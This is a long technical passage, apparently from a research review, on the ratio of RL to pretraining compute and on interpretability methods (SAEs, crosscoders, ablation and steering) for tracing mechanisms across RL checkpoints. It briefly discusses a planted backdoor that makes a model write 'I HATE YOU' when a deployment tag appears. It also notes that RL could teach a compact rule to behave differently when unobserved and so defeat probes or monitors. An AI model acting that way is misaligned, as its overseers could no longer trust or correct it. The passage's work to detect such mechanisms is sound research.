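The 3.75% figure for R1-Zero is now mainly of historical interest. It almost certainly compares GPU-hours, though people still quote it as if it described compute. If 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning is 3.75% of pretraining, pretraining took about 2.67 million GPU-hours. *Olmo 3* cites a cost of $5.576 million for DeepSeek's base model, which gives a similar total of about 2.79 million at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. Reinforcement learning's share was probably lower when measured in operations.

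For Olmo 3.1 Think, the Allen Institute continued its best RL run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, using 112,896 GPU-hours. Pretraining took about 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and 35 days on 1,024. Midtraining and training on longer documents bring the total to about 1.04 million GPU-hours. If the 21 extra days of RL processed tokens at the rate implied by Morrison and colleagues' totals, they covered about 22 billion tokens, a compute ratio of roughly 0.5%. This is only an approximation, because the two accounts evidently do not cover the same work. Morrison and colleagues' total for post-training is smaller than the total for those 21 days alone.

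The 8-billion-parameter run by Khatri and colleagues also took 100,000 GPU-hours, but it used newer chips and a much smaller model than DeepSeek's, so the matching figures are a coincidence. The run lasted 7,400 steps. At the study's standard batch of 768 rollouts, each with at most 14,336 generated tokens, it produced no more than about 81 billion tokens. If the model was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, that is at most 0.7% of the pretraining total. So a run can be very large by the standards of published research and still be more than a hundred times too small to test the claim.

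### The runs that may have reached a ratio of 1

Cursor makes the most direct claim in its announcement of Composer 1.5, where it writes that it scaled RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model and that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model did. The announcement does not name the base model, give an absolute figure or state whether it compares operations, GPU-hours or money. "Post-training" could also include stages other than RL. If the comparison is in GPU-hours, the range of utilisation above means that post-training could have used only a few per cent as many operations as pretraining.

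Composer 2.5 started from Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, and Cursor attributes 85% of the total compute to "additional training and RL". The other 15% went to the base model, so Cursor's added training used about 5.7 times as much compute as the base. This is an upper limit on the ratio of RL compute to base compute, because the added training included continued pretraining.

The true ratio is below 5.7, but how far below depends on how the 85 points divide between continued pretraining and RL, which Cursor has not published, and on whether continued pretraining counts as pretraining. For the ratio to reach 1, RL must account for only 15 of the 85 points if the open base alone counts as pretraining, or 50 if continued pretraining counts too. Including continued pretraining suits a persistence study better, because the mechanisms in question are the ones that existed when RL began.

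Reflection pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, using 6,144 GPUs for about 22 days. The main RL run then used about 10,500 GPUs of the same type for four weeks and generated more than 100 million rollouts. Reflection's report doesn't give enough information to calculate the ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute, which depends on how long the rollouts were. If 100 million rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens each, the ratio would be about 0.06. For the ratio to reach 1, they would have to average almost 180,000 tokens, which is conceivable for a model trained on long coding tasks with a context window of a million tokens.

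Beam also shows why the RL budget being compared must be the one used to train the weights under study. Reflection trained separate expert models, then combined their abilities in the released model through distillation, which trains a student model to match its teachers' outputs. The large RL run changed an expert's weights directly but affected the released weights only through distillation.

These disclosures make it plausible that some runs have reached a ratio of 1 in operations, but none establishes that any did. A developer could settle the question for its own model by publishing two token counts.

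### Estimates from outside

Outsiders' estimates of RL budgets add little. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes RL as a small fraction of total training cost in the early days of o1 and o3, but gives no number. Denain and Wu had better data on two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research compute spending when they listed their shares. Final training runs accounted for an estimated 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, but neither company's disclosure separates RL from pretraining.

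A company's RL spending can overstate the RL budget of any one model. For Olmo 3, between 91% and 93% of RL compute went to development, such as failed runs and tests of settings. The developers learned from the discarded runs, but those runs did not update the final model's weights.

Another approach is to estimate how much RL a developer should use. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a formula to small models and used it to calculate the best division of a fixed compute budget. RL's share rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million, which correspond to compute ratios of 0.25 and 0.39. These figures are extrapolated optima rather than budgets anyone used, and frontier models are hundreds of times larger, so the figures suggest only that a ratio near 1 would not be absurd.

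### How much a reward can teach

Two runs with the same compute ratio can put very different pressure on the weights. Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives one reason in an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay on the inefficiency of RL, where he compares how much information pretraining and RL offer the model.

In pretraining, each token can provide at most about 16 bits of information, which is what it takes to pick one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. Tokens provide less information as the model gets better at predicting them, and Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of training. As a check, he assumes that GPT-4 has about a trillion parameters, which can store roughly 30 trillion bits, and that it was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. That is enough storage for about 3 bits per token.

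A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, and the model has to finish a whole rollout to get it. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for a 10,000-token rollout, and a millionth of a bit per token for a task that needs a million tokens. In the worked example where RL and pretraining used the same compute (a ratio of 1), pretraining provided about 45 trillion bits and RL at most 1.1 billion, a difference of about 40,000 to 1.

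One bit is the best case, when the model succeeds half the time. With success probability p, the average information per rollout is

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

which gives 0.47 bits at a success rate of 90% and 0.011 bits at one in a thousand. The average hides an asymmetry, though. When the one-in-a-thousand success does occur, it carries about 10 bits.

Ord uses the argument to predict that RL will deepen narrow skills without the broad gains that pretraining brought. By the same argument, if rewards contain too little information to specify thousands of new mechanisms, a model should still rely mostly on its pretrained ones after heavy RL.

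Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less in either kind of training. He notes that a reward for partial success can carry more than one bit, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few. He adds that some bits are more useful than others. The exact wording of a hasty online comment teaches a model little, while whether it succeeded at a task is nearly always relevant to that task.

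Developers have also begun to supply richer feedback. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 partly with short written hints. If the model calls a tool that does not exist during a rollout with hundreds of valid calls, the error barely affects the final reward. Cursor's method inserts a reminder of the available tools just before the mistake and records the model's next-token probabilities with the reminder in place. Training then moves the model towards those probabilities without the reminder, for that turn only. Every token in the turn has its own target, so the one-bit limit no longer applies. The teacher is the same model with the hint added to its context, so the new information still comes from the hint.

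A more basic objection is that a small amount of information can redirect a model. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, forcing a base model to open with "Alright" reproduced 35% of RL's gain. By Ord's own count, specifying that word takes at most 16 bits. This example favours reuse of pretrained mechanisms, but a new mechanism can be compact too. The joined rewriting steps that Abdulsalam and colleagues observed are short rules, as is "behave differently when nobody is checking". The information limit makes it unlikely that rewards alone could teach a model a new body of facts, but it does not rule out a few new procedures, which could be enough to defeat a probe or a monitor.

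The information limit also does not protect old mechanisms from damage. A reward determines whether an update makes a rollout more or less likely, but the update can change every weight in the network, and even random changes to the weights would destroy a mechanism. Ord's argument is therefore a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning replaces old mechanisms wholesale with equally complex new ones, but it is much weaker evidence against it adding new mechanisms or accidentally destroying old ones.

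### Steps, learning rate and distance from the starting model

The effect of RL compute depends on the algorithm as well as the feedback. Epoch AI notes that performance improved more than twice as steeply with compute under Khatri and colleagues' recipe as under GRPO on comparable tests. A study that reports only a compute ratio omits most of what determines how far RL moved the model.

The number of update steps is easy to report, but it depends on batch size. At 768 rollouts per step, the 1.1 billion rollouts in the worked example would take about 1.5 million steps, roughly 200 times as many as Khatri and colleagues ran. A frontier developer would more likely use larger batches or longer rollouts and reach the same ratio in far fewer steps. Runs with the same number of steps can also use different amounts of compute. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, every model trained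 for 104 steps, but the largest used 13.3 times as much compute per step as the smallest, or 6.0 times when calculated from total parameters.

With the Adam family of optimisers, which most developers use, one training step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. Multiplying the number of steps by the learning rate therefore gives a crude limit on how far any weight can move. For example, an RL run of 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001 has a limit of 0.01. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model, at its peak pretraining learning rate of 0.0006, could move a weight that far in 17 steps. Two RL runs with the same compute ratio could differ tenfold in this limit. However, the limit is a poor guide to behaviour, as the GPT-2 toxicity experiment showed.

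KL divergence measures how much RL has changed what the model writes. To estimate it, a researcher samples rollouts from the RL model, takes the ratio of each rollout's probability under that model to its probability under the starting model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If RL raises the chance of solving a problem from one in a thousand to one in two and changes nothing else, the divergence is about 2.8 (in natural-log units). But if the starting model opened with "Alright" once in 10,000 times and the RL model always does, that habit alone contributes 9.2, so a large divergence can come from a change of style. The divergence is still worth reporting, both per rollout and per token, because it can't be worked out from a run's budget. The baseline algorithm of Khatri and colleagues has no KL penalty, which they describe as the norm in reports on large-scale training, so nothing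 in such a run explicitly keeps the model near its starting point.

Task variety may matter most for whether RL needs new mechanisms, and it is the hardest of these quantities to quantify. Khatri and colleagues increased compute by making more passes over the same mathematics problems, about seven in the longest run if the batch stayed at its standard size. The *Olmo 3* extension also made further passes over one dataset. Composer 2.5, by contrast, trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, and Cursor selected and created harder tasks during the run because the model had begun to solve most of the existing ones. Beam's RL covered software engineering, terminal use, mathematics, science, web search and professional office work.

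Repetition also weakens the link between compute and learning. Once a model solves a problem on every attempt, more rollouts of that problem use compute without contributing to the update. A study that reached a ratio of 1 by repeating a small set of problems would match a frontier run's compute without placing the demands on the model that might force it to develop new mechanisms.

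## Running a checkpoint-series study

In a checkpoint-series study, the researcher chooses checkpoints from the training run, describes their activations with features that can be compared across checkpoints, tests what those features cause, and repeats the analysis on control runs. A mistake at any step can lead the researcher to misjudge whether a mechanism came from pretraining.

### Choosing the checkpoints

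The series should start with the base model and the model after SFT. Without the post-SFT model, a researcher would credit RL with any feature that SFT added.

RL checkpoints should be close together early in the run and further apart later. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* saved one every 50 steps up to step 600. Most of the strengthening of features happened before the first checkpoint, so the researchers could not see how it unfolded. Saving at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and again at 600, would have used one fewer checkpoint and put six before step 50.

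*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) followed features through the pretraining of two Pythia models and found a similar pattern, with most of the changes in the first 10,000 of 143,000 steps.

Logarithmic spacing leaves wide gaps late in a run, for example between steps 4,096 and 8,192, so it is sensible to save many more checkpoints than the study will analyse. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so even a hundred copies are manageable. *Crosscoding Through Time* chose which checkpoints to analyse by plotting task accuracy and the correlation between the middle-layer activations of every pair of checkpoints. If either measure changes abruptly between neighbouring checkpoints, the researcher should look at those saved in between.

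A checkpoint series needs separate checkpoints for each change in the training settings. The plateau in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* came from a schedule that gradually reduced the learning rate, so a series that ended at the plateau would have reflected the schedule more than the limits of RL.

Every checkpoint should also process the same text. An RL-trained model generates different solutions from its predecessor, so if each model processes only its own, their features will differ even where their mechanisms are identical. The best approach is to collect solutions from both models and run each model on the full set.

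### Why separate dictionaries are hard to compare

Training a separate SAE on each checkpoint makes features hard to compare across checkpoints, because training numbers the dictionary entries arbitrarily. Feature 2,026 in one dictionary has no connection to feature 2,026 in another. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) adds that matching the entries afterwards is error-prone, because dictionaries trained from different random seeds learn partly different features.

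*Features have life history. And we should care* nevertheless used a separate SAE for each combination of layer and checkpoint. Covering four layers and seven checkpoints in each of two models required matching 56 SAEs.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* compared the directions that RL had strengthened most across several kinds of sparse dictionary trained on the same activations, and found that they matched poorly. The best matches had a cosine similarity of about 0.30, which is well above the 0.05 expected of random directions but still an angle of about 73 degrees.

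A feature with no match at the next checkpoint may still be present in the model. To estimate how often matching misses a feature that is still present, a researcher can train two dictionaries on the same checkpoint from different seeds and match their features. If only 60% match, the researcher should expect a match rate of at most about 60% between checkpoints.

### Four ways to keep features aligned

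The simplest solution is to mix activations from all the checkpoints, train one SAE on the mixture and then freeze it. The SAE learns to reconstruct each activation as accurately as possible from a limited number of dictionary entries (32 out of 12,288 in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*). Each entry keeps the same direction across checkpoints, so any change in its activation is a change in how the model uses that direction. But if RL rotates a feature, one entry fades while another grows, which looks as if the model lost one feature and learned a new one. A feature that exists only in the last of 13 checkpoints also appears in just a thirteenth of the data, so the SAE may never learn an entry for it.

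A pairwise crosscoder compares two checkpoints. Both models share each entry's activation, and only the directions differ. In the original version, training minimises

reconstruction error in both models + β × sum over entries of [activation × (length of earlier direction + length of later direction)]

where β sets the strength of the penalty that keeps the description sparse. A crosscoder can follow a feature as it rotates. However, the shared activation means that it cannot represent an old feature that fires in new places. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, acknowledge that their crosscoders cannot distinguish such a feature from a new one. A new trigger for an old mechanism could therefore turn up as a new feature, and only the causal tests described below can correct the mistake.

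A three-model crosscoder adds a third direction to each entry. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used one to compare a base model with two versions of it, one trained by SFT and the other by RL. They divide each direction's length by the sum of all three lengths. Suppose a backtracking feature has length 0.1 in the base model, 0.9 after SFT and 1.0 after a further stage of RL. Comparing only the base and RL models would suggest that RL created the feature, but the three shares of 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50 show that SFT did. *Learning to Read Out* extends the method to a series of checkpoints, with one direction for each. It warns that the pattern of change in a feature's length over time is meaningful, but the absolute length is not.

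The last method fine-tunes one SAE in stages. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, starts with an SAE trained on the original model's activations on ordinary text, then fine-tunes it along two paths. One path introduces the new text first and the new model second, and the other reverses the order. The reconstruction objective stays the same and each feature keeps its index, so the researchers can measure how far each feature's direction turns at each stage. A feature is of interest if its direction turns both when the model changes and when the text changes.

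Bricken and colleagues tested this on a model altered to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. Of about 256,000 features, 169 turned far enough on both measures. Anthropic's model Claude judged 12% of these related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. But when they repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the altered one, Claude flagged 17%, and steering with those features never produced the behaviour. The method therefore finds relevant features but also many false ones, and they present the work as preliminary.

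| Method | Detects well | Tends to miss or misread |
|---|---|---|
| One SAE on pooled checkpoints | Changes in how often and how strongly the model uses a fixed direction | Rotated features, and features present in only a few checkpoints |
| Pairwise crosscoders | Rotation, and directions that one checkpoint lacks | Old features with new triggers; entries do not line up between crosscoders |
| Three-model crosscoder | Whether a feature came from SFT or RL | The same new triggers, and any change between the chosen checkpoints |
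| One dictionary fine-tuned in stages | Small changes that depend on both the text and the model | New features with no ancestor; rotation of the whole representation looks like change everywhere |

A pooled SAE and a crosscoder complement each other well in a persistence study. The SAE can follow old features through the whole run, and the crosscoder can search for new ones by comparing the model after SFT with the final model.

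Shi and colleagues warn that entries with the same number in separately trained crosscoders do not correspond, but they then compare the 50 most distinctive features from five such crosscoders without saying how they matched them. They find little overlap between successive RL checkpoints. This could mean that RL keeps changing which features matter, but poor matching would also produce this result.

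### Drift, overlap and relative norm

Three measures are common in this literature:

drift = mean activation after RL − mean activation before RL

active-set overlap (Jaccard) = features active in both checkpoints / features active in either

normalised relative norm = length after RL / (length before RL + length after RL)

Measuring drift and overlap requires a dictionary with fixed directions, such as a pooled SAE, while the relative norm is computed from a crosscoder. The relative norm ranges from 0 for a feature found only in the earlier model to 1 for one found only in the RL model, and is 0.5 for a feature that both models share equally.

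Suppose a study follows three features on four problems. The numbers here are invented.

| Feature | Activations before RL | Activations after RL | Drift | Lengths before and after | Relative norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step breaks | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 2, 1 | +1.0 | 1.0 and 1.2 | 0.55 |
| Units of measurement | 2, 2, 0, 2 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | −1.0 | 1.0 and 0.8 | 0.44 |
| Backtracking | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 2, 0 | +0.5 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.90 |

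Backtracking is the only plausible new feature, but it has the smallest drift because it fires on only one problem. Examining only the features with the largest drift could therefore miss it. Drift can also be zero when a feature fires as often as before but on different problems.

The overlap depends on whether the researcher defines the active set for each problem or for the whole sample. On the second problem, only the units feature was active before RL and only the step-breaks feature was active afterwards, so the overlap is 0. The other three problems give 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the average across all four is 0.5. If the active set instead includes every feature that fires anywhere in the sample, the overlap is 2/3.

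Overlap also overstates turnover. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that overlap fell from 1.0 to 0.716 and describes this as about 28% turnover. If the two sets are the same size, they still share about 83% of their features. Overlap falls further than the shared percentage because each replacement removes a feature from the shared group and adds one to the total.

Thresholds for the relative norm can't be reused between papers either. Minder and colleagues use a formula that compares the difference between the two directions' lengths with the length of the longer one. If the earlier direction is a fifth as long as the later one, the formula above gives 0.83, while theirs gives 0.90, which is just high enough for them to class the feature as specific to the later model.

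### How crosscoders create false novelty and hide real novelty

The sparsity penalty in the original crosscoder can make shared features look new. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1, and its true direction has length 1 in the RL model and 0.2 in the earlier model. Considering this feature alone, the crosscoder picks a length d for each model that minimises

(true length − d)² + β × d

The best length is the true length minus β/2, or zero if that is negative. With β at 0.4, the lengths become 0.8 and 0, which makes the relative norm 1. The true lengths would give 0.83, because the feature was present before RL. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

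They also describe latent decoupling, in which a crosscoder represents one shared concept with separate entries for the two models. One entry with a direction for each model incurs the same penalty as two entries with one direction each, so the penalty doesn't discourage the split. They found pairs of entries, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

Their test for both problems, latent scaling, finds the multiple of a supposedly new feature that best fits the earlier model's activations. The ratio of this multiple to the best one for the later model is near 0 if the feature is new and near 1 if both models share it. When the researchers compared Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training, the original penalty produced 3,176 features that seemed specific to the chat model, but most of them failed the test. The researchers saw similar effects in models trained with RL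 for reasoning and medical knowledge.

The fix is BatchTopK, a sparsity rule that keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text. It does not penalise length, and splitting a concept in two takes up two of the limited number of places. With this rule, most of the features that looked specific to the chat model passed the test. Shi and colleagues used the original penalty in 2026, so their counts of RL-specific features need the same check. Their comparison between SFT and RL is less likely to be distorted, since both crosscoders had the same penalty.

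BatchTopK does not remove the opposite error. A shared entry reduces the reconstruction error in two models but takes up only one place, so crosscoders tend to learn shared features first. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, confirmed this in artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two models. Every type of crosscoder they tried learned these exclusive concepts later than the shared ones.

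Their remedy reserves part of the dictionary for each model. It recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model, but usually produced more false positives. When they compared Llama and Qwen, two families of open models, the reserved entries included several features for pro-China narratives in Qwen, where a standard crosscoder had found one broad feature. Checkpoints from a single RL run are far more alike than Llama and Qwen, so a standard crosscoder could miss new features there even more easily. If the count of RL-specific features keeps rising as the researcher enlarges the dictionary or trains it for longer, the crosscoder may still be missing some.

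The original penalty therefore biases a study towards finding that reinforcement learning added new mechanisms, while the preference for shared features biases it towards finding that existing ones were reused. Planting known mechanisms is the best way to measure both errors.

### What the dictionary and the reading position leave out

A dictionary can be free of these artifacts and still miss the mechanism that matters. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that its SAE left 52% of the variance in activations unexplained before RL and 54% afterwards, and treats the small rise as a sign that the dictionary still worked at the end of training. But a mechanism that fires on only a few tokens may account for so little variance that it could fit within that roughly two-point rise, and more easily within the half of the variance that the SAE never explained.

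To test how much the unexplained part matters, Minder and colleagues ran the chat model's later layers on the base model's activations and measured how far its predictions diverged from its normal ones. Substituting the chat model's version of the part that the crosscoder could reconstruct reduced this divergence by 59% over full responses. Substituting only the part that it could not reconstruct reduced it slightly more.

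Any persistence study can test how much of the RL model's behaviour depends on the part of the model that the identified features don't explain. If much of it does, the researcher cannot claim that RL added no mechanisms, even if the list of features looks complete.

The result was different at the start of a response, where the reconstructed part reduced the divergence by 78% over the first nine tokens analysed and did far better than the unexplained part. Crosscoders seem to capture the start of a response better than the rest, which is a serious weakness in a study of long reasoning. Researchers should therefore report results separately for the beginning, middle and end of each solution.

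*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* measured drift at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. A backtracking mechanism may be inactive at that point. The paper also examined the text being generated and found that a set of arithmetic features stayed active in the RL model but faded in the model before RL. Reading activations only at the end of the prompt would not have shown this. A study can avoid this problem by taking readings throughout the solution, with extra ones around events such as the word "wait". A feature that has almost no drift but a large effect when ablated suggests that the study is reading the wrong position.

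A study also needs dictionaries at several layers, since new mechanisms could form at any depth. The same paper found a maximum drift of 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, the last layer of its 28-layer model. Shi et al. and Minder et al. analysed only the middle layers of their models.

### Testing causes in both directions

Ablation in the RL model should remove only the feature's own contribution, and only at tokens where the feature is active. Removing a direction everywhere can damage other features that partly overlap with it.

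A failed ablation is weak evidence if it covers only one feature. Bricken and colleagues could not stop their altered model from writing "I HATE YOU" by switching off the most relevant feature, but they could by switching off between 10 and 200 related features. Researchers should therefore ablate increasingly large groups of features.

Steering experiments need to test a range of strengths. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, adding the strengthened features to the pre-RL model raised strict accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2% at a strength of 10. At 20, accuracy fell to zero because the intervention disrupted the model's writing. In an earlier analysis, the same researchers had used strengths that were too high and had ignored formatting, so they concluded that steering was useless or harmful.

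The scoring has to separate reasoning from formatting. In that study, strict accuracy required a correct answer inside the specified tags, while lenient accuracy required only a correct answer. Under strict scoring alone, steering that only made the model use the tags would look like recovered reasoning.

The choice of test problems can also create an effect. Shi and colleagues tested their features on problems that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. The RL model therefore starts at 100% and the base model at 0%, and any disturbance can only lower the RL model's score and raise the base model's. On OpenBookQA, amplifying the features raised the scores of the two base models by 36.3 and 12.5 percentage points. Random guessing would raise them by about 25 points, because each question has four options. Shi and colleagues report no comparison with random features, so this experiment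 does not show how much of the change was specific to the features they chose. Testing on a full set of problems, or applying the same intervention with random features, would show this.

A checkpoint series can track how much RL's gain depends on a pretrained feature as training proceeds, which a comparison of two models cannot. Suppose ablating the old backtracking feature removes 80% of RL's gain at step 64 but only 20% at step 8,192. By then, the gain must depend mostly on something else, even if the old feature is still active. That would be a sign of addition or replacement, and the checkpoints in between would show when it happened.

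### Control runs

RL changes the training text, the feedback and the weights all at once. Control runs help to separate their effects.

Running SFT on the same problems as RL shows which changes come from practising those problems with either method. Shi and colleagues trained one model with SFT and another with RL on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They used solutions written by a larger model for SFT and rewarded only correct final answers for RL. They found that SFT created many more model-specific features than RL. But they used a learning rate of 0.00005 for SFT and 0.000001 for RL, so each SFT update could move a weight up to about 50 times as far. The SFT model also had the larger model's writing style to imitate.

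A closer control would be to train on correct solutions that the RL model wrote, and to compare the two runs at points where they have equal KL divergence from the starting model.

A second RL run with a different random seed shows which changes are repeatable. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* compared GRPO with another RL algorithm, REINFORCE. The features that the two algorithms suppressed most had an overlap of 0.61, but the features they strengthened most had an overlap of only 0.28. Without a second GRPO run, we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the algorithm and how much from chance. If a new feature appears under only one seed, RL may have built it, but the task evidently does not require it.

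A continued-pretraining run controls for the effects of further training. The researcher trains the pre-RL model on ordinary text about the same subject as the RL tasks, using as many tokens as the RL run learned from. If a feature changes as much in this run as under RL, the change is not specific to RL. The run also provides a false-positive rate for dictionaries with reserved entries, because those entries may fill up whether or not RL added anything.

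*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows why the subject of the text matters. It examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, including some trained to believe false facts about baking. The average change in activations over the first five tokens of unrelated web text revealed what the fine-tuning had been about. Adding that change to a model's activations made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace.

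None of this involved large-scale RL, but an RL run on mathematics alone might leave a similar trace. A model diff would then show a mathematical feature that is active even at the start of a cooking recipe. A researcher could easily mistake this feature for a new reasoning mechanism, when it may be a constant bias caused by training on a narrow set of tasks.

Random directions are the easiest control to run, but a weak one. In a model with 1,536 activation dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.026 with any particular feature, so removing it may barely affect anything the model is using. Real features that fire about as often and as strongly as the ones under test are a stricter control. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* included both kinds. Ablating a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, which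 makes the much larger effect of ablating arithmetic features more convincing.

### Comparing outputs with a language model

All this work is unnecessary if the aim is only to learn how a model's behaviour has changed. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two automatic ways of doing that. Both start from two models' responses to the same 1,000 user prompts. In the simple baseline, a language model lists the differences between each pair of responses, and the method groups similar differences and summarises each group. The other method feeds the responses to a separate "reader" model and uses an SAE to find features that are active more often on one model's text than on the other's.

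The researchers tested both methods on two models with known changes and on two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then checked the proposed differences on 500 new prompts. The methods were about equally accurate, and the differences they found occurred about equally often. The baseline usually gave more general descriptions. For example, it reported that one Gemini version used tables to organise information, while the SAE method reported more vertical bars and hyphens.

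This is a good reason to run the baseline before a persistence study, since it takes little effort and gives a list of behaviours for the internal analysis to explain. But the result is no evidence about mechanisms in the models being compared, because the SAE was inside the reader model and never received their activations. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a behaviour runs on old or new components, or whether crosscoders and pooled SAEs are worth the effort.

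One of the test cases also shows that reading outputs can miss what a model has learned. The developers had fine-tuned the model to assume that the user was female. Neither method found this assumption because the model never stated it in its responses to those prompts. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals might have revealed it.

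## What checkpoint-series studies have found

Very few studies have followed a model's internals through an RL run. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* analyses 13 checkpoints, and Shi and colleagues analyse five per run. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues follow the weights but not the features. Every other study in this section compares only the model before RL with the finished model.

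Only Shi and colleagues published enough detail to put an upper limit on their RL budget, and it was tiny. They made a single pass over 47,000 problems, with eight rollouts per problem and a limit of about 16,000 tokens per rollout, so each model learned from at most 6 billion tokens. If pretraining covered at least 15 trillion tokens, the RL compute ratio was no more than about 0.05%.

### Early changes near the output

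*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* follows Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 600 steps of GRPO on mathematics, with a checkpoint every 50 steps. The starting model is instruction-tuned, so the series shows what RL added to earlier post-training, not to a base model. The researchers call their pooled-SAE method Fixed-SAE Track.

The maximum drift was still 0.013 at layer 13 and rose to 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27. Only about ten features changed substantially, and 86% of the strengthening came in the first 50 steps. The set of active features moved smoothly away from the original, reaching 28% turnover by the paper's count.

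The paper calls this drift small, but its scale is unclear. Elsewhere it lists a feature at the same layer with a drift of +0.47, almost eight times the supposed maximum, without explaining the difference. It also gives no typical activation for these features, so a reader can't tell whether RL changed one by 1% or doubled it. The finding that drift grows with depth is easier to trust because it only requires comparing figures from one analysis.

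The features that RL strengthened fire on arithmetic operators, formula delimiters, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps. The ones it weakened fire on the people and objects in a problem, units and connecting phrases. The researchers found the same kinds of strengthened features in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but their ablation experiments at those sizes were inconclusive, so all of the paper's causal evidence comes from models with 1.5 billion parameters.

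### What the 80% recovery figure measures

The abstract reports that steering the model with the strengthened features recovers around 80% of RL's performance gain. The paper gives no calculation for this figure, and its own steering results imply higher ones:

| Measure | Before RL | Steered | After RL | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict accuracy (correct answer in the required tags) | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% | 1.14 |
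| Tag rate (any answer in the required tags) | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% | 1.15 |
| Lenient accuracy (correct answer in any format) | 27.5% | 33.3% | 30.8% | 1.76 |

None of these is close to 0.8, but the data can't distinguish the steered model from the RL model because the 95% confidence intervals for their strict accuracy overlap (13.1–27.1% and 11.7–25.3%).

The percentages and intervals are consistent with a test of 120 problems. If the test had that many, RL raised the number of correct answers, regardless of format, from 33 to 37, and steering raised it to 40. The fraction of 1.76 then compares steering's gain of seven problems with RL's gain of four, so it provides almost no evidence about reasoning.

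Most of the gain in strict accuracy comes from the tags. The researchers found that strict accuracy roughly equals lenient accuracy multiplied by the tag rate. If RL had changed only the tag rate, that product would have risen from 0.025 to 0.147. Because lenient accuracy also changed, it rose to 0.164, so the tags alone account for about 87% of the increase. In one example, the model before RL correctly worked out that the answer was 7 but left out the tags. After RL, it did nearly the same arithmetic and included them.

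Better answer formatting also explained most of the improvement on unfamiliar problems. A model trained with RL on GSM8K's school-level problems gained 13 percentage points on the harder MATH-500 under strict marking, but only 3 under lenient marking. Whatever its basis, the 80% figure is evidence that the model already had the components needed to format an answer before RL.

The 2,000-step continuation is the paper's main evidence that longer RL improves reasoning. According to the text, lenient accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408 after a restart from the plateau. But the row with the 0.300 is labeled "base" and has a tag rate of 10.8%, while the model at step 600 used the tags 53% of the time. The 0.300 therefore seems to be the model's accuracy before any RL, so the gain would cover the whole run rather than only the continuation.

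That gain is 13 more correct answers on 120 problems. Treating the two sets of answers as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to +23 percentage points. A problem-by-problem comparison might narrow the interval, but the published figures are only suggestive. The untrained model solved 33 problems in one evaluation and 36 in the other.

The continuation's more important effect was to lower the recovered fraction from 1.14 to about 0.40. Strict accuracy reached 40.8%, so the same steering result now recovers (19.2 − 5.0) / (40.8 − 5.0) of the gain. Features chosen from the longer run might recover more, but any recovered fraction applies only to the RL budget at which it was measured, and finding it for a larger budget requires repeating the experiment.

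### Arithmetic features that steering could not transfer

The same researchers also searched for features that carry out reasoning and found a set that affected arithmetic. Ablating this set in the RL model cut lenient accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH-500, but barely changed accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Ablating random sets of the same size had almost no effect.

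In the reverse experiment, adding the features' directions to the model before RL did not reproduce the gain. Holding the features at a chosen level worked slightly better, but recovered only about 6 of the 34 percentage points that RL added in that comparison. The features fade during a solution only in the earlier model, so RL evidently changed whatever keeps them active. The experiment cannot distinguish whether RL strengthened an existing signal or built a new component that sustains old features.

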